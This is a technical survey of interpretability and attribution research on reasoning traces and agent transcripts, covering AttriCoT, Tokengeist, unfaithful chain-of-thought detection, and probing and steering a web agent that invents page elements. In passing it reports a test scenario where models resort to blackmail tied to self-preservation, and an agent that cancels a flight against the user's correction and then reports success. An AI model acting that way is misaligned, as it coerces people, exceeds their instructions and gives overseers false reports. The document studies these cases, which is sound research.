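Suppose a trace has 40 steps and each explanation is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are correct is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With a probability of 0.99 per step, it is about 67%. For an even chance of explaining all 4,208 tokens of an average trace correctly, the probability per token would have to be about 0.9998.

Independence means that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. This is probably false. For example, a transcoder that represents arithmetic badly will cause mistakes at many steps of the same calculation. When mistakes cluster like this, more chains are entirely correct, but those with any mistakes tend to have several. Without assuming independence, the chance that all 40 steps are correct could be anywhere from 60% to 99% if each step has a 0.99 chance of being correct,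 and anywhere from zero to 95% if each has a 0.95 chance. At 0.95, the expected number of wrong steps is two whether or not the steps are independent.

The calculation also treats every step as necessary. In the base-16 trace, sentences 46 to 62 only confirm results that were already correct. A wrong explanation of one of these sentences would make an account of why the model answered 19 only slightly less accurate.

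Using larger units reduces the number of steps. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds one small attribution graph per sentence to detect unfaithful reasoning, meaning a trace that does not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. In each sentence, the method looks for tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It keeps a few of these and traces back from the last one.

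A neural network then compresses each graph into a vector. The software also averages the model's activations at a middle layer over each sentence, producing a second series of vectors that represents the written reasoning. The detector measures how well the two series match and flags the trace as unfaithful if the match is poor.

On traces from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the detector was right in 69% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. A language model that judged the traces from their text alone was right in 53% to 74%. On F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, the detector beat the best competing method by only 1.4 to 4.2 points. Selecting tokens roughly halved the memory needed. An earlier method that traced every token ran out of memory on an 80 GB chip for two of the four datasets.

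This makes it practical to build graphs for longer reasoning, but it doesn't join them as composition requires, because Shen and colleagues trace influence only within a sentence. They link each sentence to the next one, and to later sentences with similar vectors, without checking whether one influenced the other. The labels are another weakness. People assigned them by applying criteria for unfaithful reasoning to the visible trace, without knowing what the model computed, and the detector learned to reproduce their judgments.

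### Changing an early sentence

If a researcher changes sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, the model will write different text from sentence 14 on, and the graphs of the original sentences won't describe the new text. The researcher can either hold the later text fixed and measure the direct effect of the change on it, or let the model rewrite it, as resampling does, and measure the total effect.

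Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, hold the text fixed. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the question and the trace into units, such as sentences. It deletes one unit at a time, runs the model over the remaining text and records how probable each later unit still is. It then fits the equation

sₜ = γₜ + Σᵢ αᵢₜ I(xᵢ) + Σⱼ βⱼₜ I(yⱼ) + uₜ,

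where

- sₜ is the average log probability of the tokens in unit *t*;
- I(xᵢ) is 1 if unit *i* of the question is present and 0 if it is deleted, and I(yⱼ) does the same for unit *j* of the trace, with *j* earlier than *t*;
- αᵢₜ and βⱼₜ are the effects to be estimated;
- γₜ is a constant and uₜ covers everything else.

When the method deletes only one unit at a time and fits the equation without a penalty on large effects, each estimate equals the drop in log probability that the deletion caused. If deleting sentence 13 lowers the average log probability of sentence 20 from −0.5 to −0.9, the effect of sentence 13 on sentence 20 is 0.4.

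The number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of units, because one pass measures how deleting a unit affects all later units. A trace of 144 sentences with a three-sentence question needs 148 passes, including one over the original text, to measure about 10,000 effects of one sentence on another. This takes far less compute than resampling because the model generates no new text. AttriCoT needs the model's token probabilities, but not its activations.

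Bogdan and colleagues also keep the text fixed but intervene inside the model. They block all attention to one sentence and measure how much the predictions for later tokens change. In the base-16 trace, this linked sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its answer of 20, to sentences 43 and 66, where it notes the discrepancy and then explains it. Across the 20 traces, the results had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, since resampling includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. Still, with correlations this low, researchers can't substitute one method for the other.

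Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with this method on four models and five datasets. They deleted the sentences each method ranked as most important for a later sentence and measured how far the later sentence's log probability fell. On a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of the attention method, depending on the model. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because it measures almost the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates.

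They also asked language models to read the traces and rank the sentences. On the same maths problems, AttriCoT scored between 1.4 and 2.3 times as high as the best of these rankings. It seems that even a capable reader can't reliably tell from the text which sentences the model relied on.

The equation for AttriCoT assumes that effects are additive. If two sentences both state that the decimal value is 419,430, deleting either one may change almost nothing because the other remains. Both then get scores close to zero, although the answer depends on having at least one of them. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own methods. Wei and colleagues tried adding passes that deleted two units together, which improved the scores slightly, but the equation still has no term for a pair.

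Repetition also complicates resampling, because a model may bring up an idea again after a researcher removes it. Macar and colleagues studied this in a test scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and intervened again whenever the idea came back, until it stayed out of the trace. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When the idea stayed out, sentences that set out a plan mattered more than the rest, and statements about self-preservation had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. A change from 50% to 53% in a choice between two answers corresponds to about 0.002.

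The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on whether the model wrote it. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the effects were mostly close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. Tests that edit the text by hand can therefore make a step look unimportant when it isn't. AttriCoT may share this weakness, since a deletion can leave text that the model would never have written.

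### From a list of causes to a reason

If a researcher had a correct graph for every token in the base-16 trace, the collection would include every cause in that run. But a person who asks why the model answered 19 wants to know that it switched from a faulty shortcut to converting the number. No single graph shows this, so someone would have to work it out from thousands of them.

Some of the organisation may be visible inside the model. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads, which they call receiver heads, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. In the base-16 trace, these sentences divide the text into stages: set up the conversion, compute the decimal value, find the number of binary digits, verify. A summary by stages is much closer to a reason than a list of tokens is. However, the attention a sentence receives from these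 heads correlates at only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, and also depends on the sentence's position in the trace.

A reason can also be spread across a trace without any one sentence expressing it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they chose a trace that gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and had it continue 100 times from each point.

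The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. The new prompt did not contain the hint, so the stored keys and values could not carry it directly. The influence must have come through the text of the trace. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in traces generated with the hint.

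Sufficiently accurate graphs of single tokens would probably show each of these small influences. But each influence would look minor, and pruning might remove the ones that explain the answer. Comparing traces with and without the hint reveals the pattern without looking inside the model, but someone has to suspect the hint first.

### When two graphs look different

Summarising many graphs would be easier if the same mechanism lasted for long stretches of text. Cho and colleagues tested this on short answers from Qwen3-4B. For each token, they listed the 100 features in the prompt with the largest attributions, and measured how much the lists for different tokens overlapped. Nearby tokens had similar lists, but the lists of tokens more than about 10 positions apart overlapped no more than those of tokens from two different answers to the same prompt. On a second measure of similarity, this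 distance was about 13 positions.

The main source of influence also shifts from the prompt to the text the model has already generated, which accounts for about 55% of the influence by position 30. If reasoning traces behave the same way, a graph of one token is little help in explaining how the model produces a token two sentences later.

However, different graphs can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a simple copying task in which the model has to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated search found 75 circuits, three for each model in each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control).

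The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in structure, but this is weak evidence that the models copy them in different ways. Connections found only for one frequency band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits, so the search apparently picks one of several that work equally well.

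To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers that used separate components for two different rules. The tests detected the difference. They also found that a common way of evaluating circuits, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, can overstate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hide how interchangeable the circuits are.

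This affects the error calculation, because two researchers who find different circuits for the same step may both be right. It also suggests that researchers could shorten a long list of graphs by testing whether the circuit from one step works at another and, if it does, treating the two as one mechanism. But Bayat Makou and colleagues tested only connections between whole components, not the features and token positions that Cho and colleagues compared. The change after a dozen tokens may therefore be a real change of mechanism.

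Cho and colleagues also tested whether the influence they traced from one reasoning step to another predicts the effect of an intervention. They used Qwen3-0.6B on maths problems with up to 12 steps. They changed the five features at an earlier step that seemed most responsible for a certain kind of later step, and measured whether that kind became more likely. The rank correlation between the strength of the change and the result was 0.64 for the first step's effect on the second, and 0.27 for its effect on the twelfth. It was close to zero for most other pairs and averaged 0.13 overall. Because the model was very small and they changed only five features at a time, the weak correlations could mean that the method misses most of the links between steps, or that there are few such links.

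## Tokengeist: following a claim back through a conversation

A conversation with an agent is already divided into turns, which are larger and more natural units than the tokens or sentences of a reasoning trace. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) ask which earlier turns an agent's statement depends on, and which still earlier turns those depended on.

In the main example, a customer cancels a flight through an airline's support agent. In turn 28, the agent writes "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". It had worked this out in turn 24 from the customer's health reason for cancelling, given in turn 23, and an insurance field in a record that a tool returned in turn 9. The agent could look up that record because the customer had supplied a user ID in turn 3.

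Most attribution methods score all the earlier text once, by its apparent influence on the claim. Tang and colleagues call this flat attribution. Here it gives the highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance, and it misses turns 23 and 3. Anyone checking the refund would be looking at a turn that can neither support nor refute it.

### How the tracing works

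Tokengeist applies an existing scoring method repeatedly, working backwards from the claim:

1. It takes a span (a run of consecutive tokens, at first the refund claim) and splits all the turns before it into sentences.
2. It scores each sentence by its influence on the span.
3. It gives each earlier turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence and keeps the top three turns.
4. If one of these is an assistant turn, it returns to step 1 with that whole turn as the new span. If it is a tool result, it follows a fixed link to the assistant turn that called the tool and continues from there. If it is a user or system turn, the path stops, because the content came from outside.

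The fixed link is necessary because the model did not generate the tool result, so there is no attention from that step for the software to read. Paths also stop after eight links. When two paths reach the same turn, they join, so the result is a graph. Finally, the software removes every link whose score is less than 85% of the highest score among links from the same turn.

The simplest scoring method uses averaged attention:

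score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ,

where *i* runs over the *n* tokens of the span, *j* runs over the tokens of the sentence, and Āᵢⱼ is the attention from *i* to *j*, averaged over all layers and heads. If each token of the refund claim gives a sentence 2% of its attention on average, the sentence scores 0.02.

This also explains why a single pass fails. In turn 24, the agent wrote that the customer qualifies for a refund. By turn 28, it can copy this conclusion without attending again to the customer's reason in turn 23, so turn 23 gets a low score although the claim depends on it. Tang and colleagues use the term "provenance collapse" for cases where an original source scores low because an intermediate turn has already absorbed its content.

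### The benchmark and its answer key

MTCABench measures the effect on 3,970 spans from 685 conversations. ConFETTI, a set of dialogues that people simulated, supplies 109 of the conversations. The other 576 come from TauBench, where GPT-4.1 served simulated airline and retail customers. The answer for each span is a graph of the turns that led to it. The longest path in a graph averages 3.6 links on ConFETTI and 6.9 on TauBench, and the longest path overall has 17.

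Language models produced almost all of the answers. GPT-5.4 chose the spans and drew the first graphs, and 18.9% of those graphs had formal defects, such as a quotation that does not appear in the cited turn or a link that runs forward in time. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of the graphs and accepted 95% as correct or nearly correct, though at first they agreed exactly on only 64. They then improved the instructions, and three newer models redrew all the graphs.

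A majority vote selected one graph for each span. One researcher settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph. The final graphs have no formal defects, but they can still be wrong, and people checked only a small part of the final version.

The models were told to include a turn only if its content was causally necessary for a later one. They had to judge this from the text, and nobody removed the turn to see whether the agent would have written something else. A high score on MTCABench therefore means agreement with what strong models think the agent relied on.

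### What recursion adds

Tang and colleagues ran Tokengeist with four small open models, which read the transcripts and supplied the attention. One of their measures was source recall, the share of original sources that the graph contains. With averaged attention, source recall was 11–38% for flat attribution and 82–94% for Tokengeist, depending on the model and dataset.

They also tried four other scoring methods:

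- AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed because averaged attention works well for some models and badly for others. It gives each attention head its own weight, learned from about 64,000 forward passes with parts of the text removed.
- AttnTrace, which combines attention scores from 30 random subsets of the text.
- Text similarity, which compares the meaning of a sentence and the span using a separate small network, and reads nothing from inside the attributing model.
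- ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. It hides random sets of sentences and fits a linear equation to the resulting changes in the span's probability.

The table shows percentages averaged over the four models, first for flat attribution and then for Tokengeist. Edge F1, the researchers' primary measure of a graph's structure, penalizes both missing and superfluous links.

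| Scoring method | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench | Edge F1, ConFETTI | Edge F1, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 33.7 → 91.9 | 15.4 → 86.9 | 38.4 → 70.3 | 18.8 → 52.5 |
| AT2 | 39.1 → 92.5 | 19.9 → 86.2 | 40.2 → 72.4 | 18.1 → 54.5 |
| AttnTrace | 46.8 → 86.6 | 28.1 → 64.8 | 24.5 → 42.5 | 11.9 → 20.8 |
| Text similarity | 59.3 → 81.9 | 42.7 → 82.8 | 26.7 → 37.4 | 10.3 → 14.7 |
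| ContextCite | 39.1 → 83.9 | 24.0 → 78.2 | 38.1 → 65.8 | 17.1 → 48.6 |

Recursion helps every method, but edge F1 and source recall are both somewhat biased towards it. A flat graph cannot contain a link between two earlier turns, so it is bound to get a low edge F1 when chains are long. Source recall doesn't penalise unnecessary turns, and Tokengeist's graphs on TauBench average about 18 turns in conversations that average 27. Picking 18 of 27 turns at random would find two-thirds of the sources on average. However, Tokengeist also does much better on node F1, which does penalise unnecessary turns. With averaged attention on TauBench, node F1 rose from at most 24% to at least 67%.

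Another control combined flat attribution with the fixed link from tool results to tool calls, without recursion into assistant turns. With averaged attention on ConFETTI, adding the link raised edge F1 from 38.4% to 56.7%, more than half of the total gain. Some of that increase is expected because the rules for the answer key require the same link. On TauBench, however, the link raised source recall only from 15.4% to 16.2%, so almost all of the increase to 86.9% came from recursion.

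The evidence on why flat attribution fails is more mixed. Models often make less use of distant text, so the early sources might score low because they are far away. To check this, Tang and colleagues compared sources at similar distances. Among sources one to four turns back on ConFETTI, flat attention found 65% of those one link from the claim and 30% of those two or three links away. On TauBench, it found 59% and 21%. So the number of links matters even when the source is close, but distance has an effect of similar size. When sources one link away were ten or more turns back, flat attention found only 32% of them on ConFETTI and 19% on TauBench.

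### Cost and limits

In the worst case, the number of scoring calls triples with every link, but most paths end early. With averaged attention, tracing one span took about 0.6 seconds on ConFETTI and 1.2 seconds on TauBench, on one Nvidia A100 chip. ContextCite took 23 and 70 seconds because every call needs 64 forward passes. Even that is much less than the one to two hours a person needs to read an attribution graph. However, Tokengeist's graphs show only which turns fed into which, not what the model computed from them.

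Tang and colleagues list several other limits. Tokengeist's accuracy is limited by its scoring method, and it improves a weak method only slightly. With AttnTrace and Phi-4-mini, for example, edge F1 on TauBench rose only from 8.7% to 9.2%. The graphs also locate information poorly within a turn. The benchmark is in English and has no runs with several agents or with memory that persists between sessions. The longest TauBench conversation has 55 turns and the longest TauBench prompt has about 12,500 tokens, so the results don't show how well tracing would work on a run of 100,000 tokens.

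### A causal account or a map?

A link from turn 24 to turn 23 could mean that the customer's reason caused the agent to write turn 24, or only that it supports what the agent wrote. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first contributive attribution and the second corroborative attribution. The two differ when a model misreads its sources, because the misread sentence caused the statement but does not support it.

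Tokengeist can find causes of this kind, at least as the annotators judge them. In one ConFETTI dialogue, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects this to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. In the answer key, this report traces back to the original request. For erroneous spans, the F1 score for finding the turns behind the error rose from 16% with flat attention to 66% with recursion, although the benchmark has only 108 such spans. Someone investigating the agent would also want to know why it ignored the correction, but the graph can't explain that because it contains only turns that seem to have had an influence.

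Most of the scoring methods aren't causal. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a high attention score does not show that removing the turn would have changed the answer. Text similarity, which uses nothing from inside a language model, reaches a source recall of 82–83% with recursion, so high source recall is not evidence about the agent's mechanism. But attention has a far higher edge F1 than text similarity, so it seems to contain real information about which turn drew on which.

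ContextCite comes closest to a causal test because it measures the effect of removing sentences, but it measures that effect on the attributing model. On TauBench, GPT-4.1 wrote the text and small open models did the attribution, so the scores show how much the small models' predictions of GPT-4.1's words depend on each sentence.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) also uses small models to trace the actions of larger ones. It defines its traces as the visible history behind an action, and explicitly not as causes inside the acting model. With Granite 3.3-2B as the small reader, ContextCite ranked the annotated source first in 38% of cases, against 57% for the paper's own method, which combines gradients with text similarity. With Qwen3.5-2B, ContextCite did better, at 42% against 38%. The text whose removal most affects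 a small reader is evidently not always the source that annotators recognise.

Joining the links causes a further problem even if each one is causal, because after the first step Tokengeist explains whole turns, not just the part that the claim used. If turn 24 had also repeated the flight date, the source of that date could enter the graph even though the refund doesn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues show how much this can matter with the example of an agent that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel may come from a policy, and the reservation number from the customer's request. They have the auditor state the question in words and use it to direct the scoring.

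### When the reader is also the writer

To address the worry about mismatched models, Tang and colleagues had the attributing model write the text as well. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the assistant's turns in all 109 ConFETTI dialogues and 129 airline conversations from TauBench, while the user turns and tool results stayed as recorded. A recorded tool result only fits if the new call makes the same request, so the researchers sampled up to eight versions of each call and kept the first that matched the original. The models reproduced 44% to 51% of the calls. When no version matched, the researchers kept the recorded turn and excluded every span that depended on it.

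Recursion still helped in every comparison. When Llama traced its own text using averaged attention, edge F1 was 83% with recursion and 53% without it on ConFETTI, and 59% and 32% on TauBench. Node F1 was also higher than on the original transcripts of the same conversations. But the selected spans had shorter chains, and the researchers treat the comparison with the original transcripts as only indicative.

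They also checked whether the attention they read from a finished transcript matches the model's attention while it was writing. In 36 turns that Llama had written, both gave the same ranking of the earlier turns, as expected when the same network reads the same tokens. When they left out the system prompt that Llama had seen while writing, the three highest-ranked turns matched in only one of the 36.

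The matched runs show that Tokengeist can read the actual attention of the model that wrote the text if the full prompt is available. They do not show that this attention caused the answer. For an agent behind a closed service, the attributing model's attention may differ greatly from the agent's own, yet Tokengeist also does well on GPT-4.1's transcripts. This suggests that its graphs describe how information moves through the text, which different models can recover, more than how one particular model processed it.

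A causal test would change something in the context and let the agent act again. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection (2026)* does this by changing only the authority of a statement's source, while the task and the statement stay the same. In the airline example, a researcher could change the customer's reason in turn 23 and see whether the agent still promises a refund, although later turns of the two runs may soon have little in common.

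If a map is enough, a strong language model could produce one by reading the transcript. The three newer annotators of MTCABench agreed with one another at a node F1 of 91–93%, while Tokengeist reached at most 83% against the answer key. That comparison favours the annotators, whose graphs make up most of the key. On the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, the best large model found the right source in 60.4% of cases. Their system, which used three small readers and called a language model only when the readers disagreed, found it in 64.5% and took about 30% less time than the fastest large model.

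## A web agent that invents page elements

Tokengeist's graphs show which turns an agent drew on, but not what the model computed from them. Aghzal and colleagues studied a model's internal computations as it operated live websites. They applied most of the standard interpretability tools to one error, in which the agent tries to use a search box or button that is not among the available actions.

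### The CarMax search box

The tasks come from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. At each step, software turns the current page into a text summary and a list of possible actions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, receives the summary, the list, the task and up to three earlier steps. It has to write a one-sentence thought and then copy one action from the list. The action includes a selector, an expression that tells the browser which element to use. In 300 episodes of at most ten steps each, the model produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were not on the list.

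One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a site that sells used cars. The agent tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the list contained no such box. It could have opened the inventory by clicking the "Shop" link in the page header.

Aghzal and colleagues think that the model often settles on a strategy, such as searching, that the website doesn't support. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which words rank highest there. In the later layers, these are generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" before an invented element, but words from the page before a valid action. At layer 24, the lens often shows the Chinese word for "search" before the English one appears, which suggests a general idea of searching more than a remembered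 label. However, part of the contrast is unavoidable, because a valid action has to repeat text from the list.

The definition of an error is also broad. A selector with one miscopied character would count, and so would a real search box that the software had left off the list. The paper doesn't break down the 32.6%.

### Changing the components

Earlier work on hallucination found that feed-forward layers can override what attention heads copy from the prompt. Weakening those layers and strengthening the heads reduced the errors. Aghzal and colleagues tested whether the same intervention works for the web agent.

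They began with single components on steps where the agent had chosen a valid action. They amplified each feed-forward layer's output tenfold, added random noise to each attention head, and measured the probability of the correct token at the start of the element's name. Changing most heads and layers made little difference. Some changes caused errors, but these were unlike the agent's natural errors, which are mostly plausible labels. Amplifying layer 15, for example, turned one valid name into "VAR-1" followed by a long row of zeros. The researchers conclude that no single component is responsible. But a tenfold amplification pushes the network far outside its normal range, so the garbled output is weak evidence of what the layer does in an ordinary error.

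Next they changed several components together. The best combination tripled the strength of all the heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. At the original error rate, it would remove 29 errors and add 16 in every 1,000 actions. Tripling the strength of the heads in both layer 22 and layer 27 fixed 5.9% of the errors and spoiled 27.6% of the valid actions. In 27 of the 44 combinations they list, the share of valid actions spoiled was larger than the share of errors fixed.

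### Looking for the text that matters

Aghzal and colleagues studied the cases where the invented name begins with "Search" to find which part of the prompt leads to the error. They used a form of activation patching that needs no second prompt. They added random noise to one part of the text, measured how far the probability of "Search" fell, and then restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time to see where the probability recovered.

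The probability of "Search" was 0.67 with noise on the task description and 0.68 with noise on the start of the selector, but only 0.33 with noise on the action list. Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 then raised the probability by 0.36, while restoring the attention or feed-forward output of any one layer raised it by at most 0.075.

The 0.36 is less informative than it looks. Layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers, and the restored position appears to be the one from which the model predicts "Search", so restoring the residual stream there would bring back the prediction almost by construction. This fits the numbers. For all three parts of the prompt, the corrupted probability and the largest recovery sum to 0.68 to 0.70, which is presumably the undisturbed probability.

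The drop to 0.33 is better evidence that the action list matters, though adding noise to a long list also disturbs far more text than adding it to a one-sentence task. The experiment did not test the agent's thought, which comes just before the action. If the thought already mentions searching, the agent could get the intention to search from there, without using the task description again.

The result also does not identify what in the list leads to the error. The cause could be the length of the list, the wording of its entries or the lack of a search box, and each would need a different remedy.

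Even the role of the list varies from step to step. In another test, which is not in the earlier draft, Aghzal and colleagues added noise to the list on valid steps. In half of these steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover its choice from the history in the prompt. The noise changed the decision only when the agent had no other source for its choice. A researcher who always disturbs the list would therefore miss the cause of many decisions.

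### Building a matched pair

To get matched pairs like those in the Mary and John experiments, Aghzal and colleagues took valid first steps, deleted the chosen action from the list and ran the agent again. The agent invented an element in only 38% of cases and chose another valid action in the other 62%, according to their project page.

The original and altered runs then diverged. At the second step, the agent chose the same element in both runs in 28% of pairs. The pages it had reached had a Jaccard similarity of 0.52, meaning that about half of the distinct words found on either page appeared on both. The researchers conclude that the runs are no longer comparable after a single step. But the similarity rose to 0.67 by the fourth step, and they report no figure for two unaltered runs, which might also diverge on live websites.

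The 38% could be more useful than the paper suggests. In these pairs, the task and page are the same and the lists differ by one entry, yet one run produces a valid action and the other an invented one. For a single forward pass, this is close to the controlled comparison that activation patching requires. Deleting an entry shifts the positions of later entries, but a researcher could instead replace the entry with one of the same length, or patch only at the prompt's last token.

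### Predicting the error

Probes worked much better than the search for components. Aghzal and colleagues trained them on every layer at three positions: the last token of the prompt, the start of the selector, and the start of the element's name within the selector. They kept all actions from an episode in the same split, with 1,433 actions for training, 282 for development and 356 for testing.

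At the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, the probe at layer 18 reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.80. This means that, given a randomly chosen error and a randomly chosen valid action, the probe would score the error higher 80% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would have an AUC of 1.

The researchers take this as a sign that the model has already committed to the invented action. On a weaker reading, the probe could be detecting only that the page is of a kind that makes the error more likely, even if the model has not yet settled on an action. The prompt contains the whole page summary, and some pages, such as those with no search box, may invite the error more than others. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only such visible facts would help to decide between the two readings.

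The signal was much stronger at the start of the selector, even in the lowest layer. By then the model has written its thought and usually the type of action. If the model invents elements more often when typing than when clicking, the probe might partly be detecting the action type.

A simple program can also catch every error of this kind by comparing the finished action with the list before the browser executes it. The probe's advantage is that it warns one short sentence and one action earlier.

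### Correcting the error

Aghzal and colleagues then used the probe's direction for steering. If w holds the probe's weights and σ the standard deviation of each number in the activation, the steering direction is

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖.

The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions, and dividing by ‖w/σ‖ gives it a length of one. The researchers added αv to the activation and tried strengths α from 10 to 80. The table shows the best results at each position. The last column applies the rates to 1,000 actions, of which 326 would be errors without steering.

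| Position | Layer | α | Errors fixed | Valid actions spoiled | Errors per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 18 | 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% | 264 |
| Start of selector | 17 | 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 95 |
| Start of element's name | 18 | 20 | 46.3% | 10.1% | 243 |

The 85% is a large effect, but it comes from steering at the start of the selector, when the model is already partway through its answer. At the last prompt token, where the probe can give an early warning, steering fixed fewer than half as many errors. At a strength of 80, steering at the start of the selector fixed no errors and spoiled 97% of the valid actions.

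The sample was probably small. The researchers tried 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and all 30 fix rates are multiples of 1/41, so the 85% most likely means 35 of 41 errors. That was the best of the 30 results, though a neighbouring layer fixed 83% with the same side effects. An action counts as fixed if it is on the list, whether or not it helps with the task.

To test whether the direction depends on the prompt's format, the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered markdown list and required the model to answer in the new format. They kept the tasks and selectors the same. The probes' accuracy fell substantially, and steering at the start of the selector fixed 58% of errors instead of 85%, while still spoiling 7% of valid actions. Some of the effect carries over, but the direction evidently depends on the format as well as on the error. Training the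 probe on several formats might reduce this dependence.

Changing the agent's design can prevent most of these errors without access to activations. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) compared several ways for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to specify an action. 34.0% of the model's actions were invalid when it wrote them out in full, compared with 2.0% when it only had to give the number of an action on a list.

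The agent still didn't always act sensibly, and tended to choose an arbitrary number when unsure. With a third set of actions, which included Google searches and opening web addresses directly, only 3.0% of actions were invalid, but 16.7% took the agent outside the required website and 32% of the addresses it opened did not exist. If the problem is a strategy that doesn't suit the site, these designs may replace a visible error with one that is harder to detect. Steering could have the same effect, since it too only makes the action valid.

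### A dictionary trained on ordinary text

The probe's direction predicts the error but has no human-readable label, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might have provided. Aghzal and colleagues used an existing SAE for the model, trained on text, and looked for the features whose activation differed most between invented and valid actions. They labelled each of the top ten features with the token it promotes most. Most of these tokens had no apparent connection with the error.

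The researchers attribute this to the SAE's training data. Ideas such as tracking a goal or committing to a strategy may be rare in ordinary text and appear only when a model acts in an environment. This is plausible, but they did not compare the SAE with one trained on agent runs. They also examined only layer 27, the last layer, because it had the largest recovery in the patching experiment. That layer mostly determines the next token, so features for a strategy may be easier to find around layers 17 and 18, where probing and steering worked best.

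### From a correction to an explanation

The probe and the steering direction help us predict when the web agent will invent a page element and prevent it from doing so, without knowing the cause. Steering may work by making the model copy more closely from the list, which would prevent the error even if a lack of copying did not cause it.

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic proposes testing explanations by whether they help predict what the model will do on related inputs. For instance, if misleading parameter names cause a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. Explanations of the CarMax error could be tested the same way. If the agent chose to search without accounting for the missing search box, it should choose the box when one is added to the list. If the error depends on the length of the list, shortening the list should make the error less likely. Neither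 experiment requires looking inside the model, and the results would narrow down what a mechanistic explanation has to account for.

### How the three assumptions fare

The study provides the most evidence against localisability. Changing the suspected components fixed few errors, and the important text was sometimes in the list and sometimes in the history. But changing one direction at one layer and one token corrected most of the errors. Much of the information that decides the outcome can therefore be changed in one place, even if many components contribute to it.

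Aghzal and colleagues accept that the direction has a causal role there, but say they don't know which components or inputs produce it. A natural next step would be to measure how much each head and feed-forward layer contributes to the direction. Scaling whole layers is a poor way to find this out, and would probably have missed the Mary and John circuit too, since its heads have different roles and sit in several layers. The results show that a few crude interventions fail, but they don't show that the computation has no compact description. The variation in the source of the decision is a more lasting problem, though researchers could study steps with a usable history separately from steps without one.

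The runs diverge, so stationarity clearly fails between steps. Within the first step, however, the 38% of deletions that worked provide usable pairs. The loss of a common baseline is therefore a serious obstacle to explaining a change over several steps, but much less of an obstacle to explaining this error.

The paper also argues that the early probe result violates "temporal locality", the idea that a decision is encoded at the point where it appears in the output. The last prompt token comes before the error but belongs to the same step, so the result doesn't show that the decision began at an earlier step. The researchers mention an earlier start only as a possibility.

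The study does not test the closed-system assumption, because it counts an action as an error if it is missing from the list in the prompt, regardless of how the website responds. The software that builds the list is the part of the study closest to the system's boundary. If it omits an element, an action on that element may look invented even though it would have worked, and the activations would not reveal the omission.

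### Does the error need a trajectory?

In their draft, Aghzal and colleagues treat invented elements as a trajectory-level failure because the output is well formed and the mistake is in what the model decided to do. But the deletion experiment produced the error at the first step, before the agent had any history. The decision to search and the attempt to use a missing search box also occur within the same answer. Episodes averaged about seven actions, so the study provides little evidence about goal drift or early mistakes whose harm appears only much later.

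The main results also come from one small model and one kind of failure. The comparison with gpt-5-nano shows that the error is not unique to Qwen, but it examined only behaviour, so the error could have a different cause in each model. The draft acknowledges this narrow scope and does not rule out a better method.

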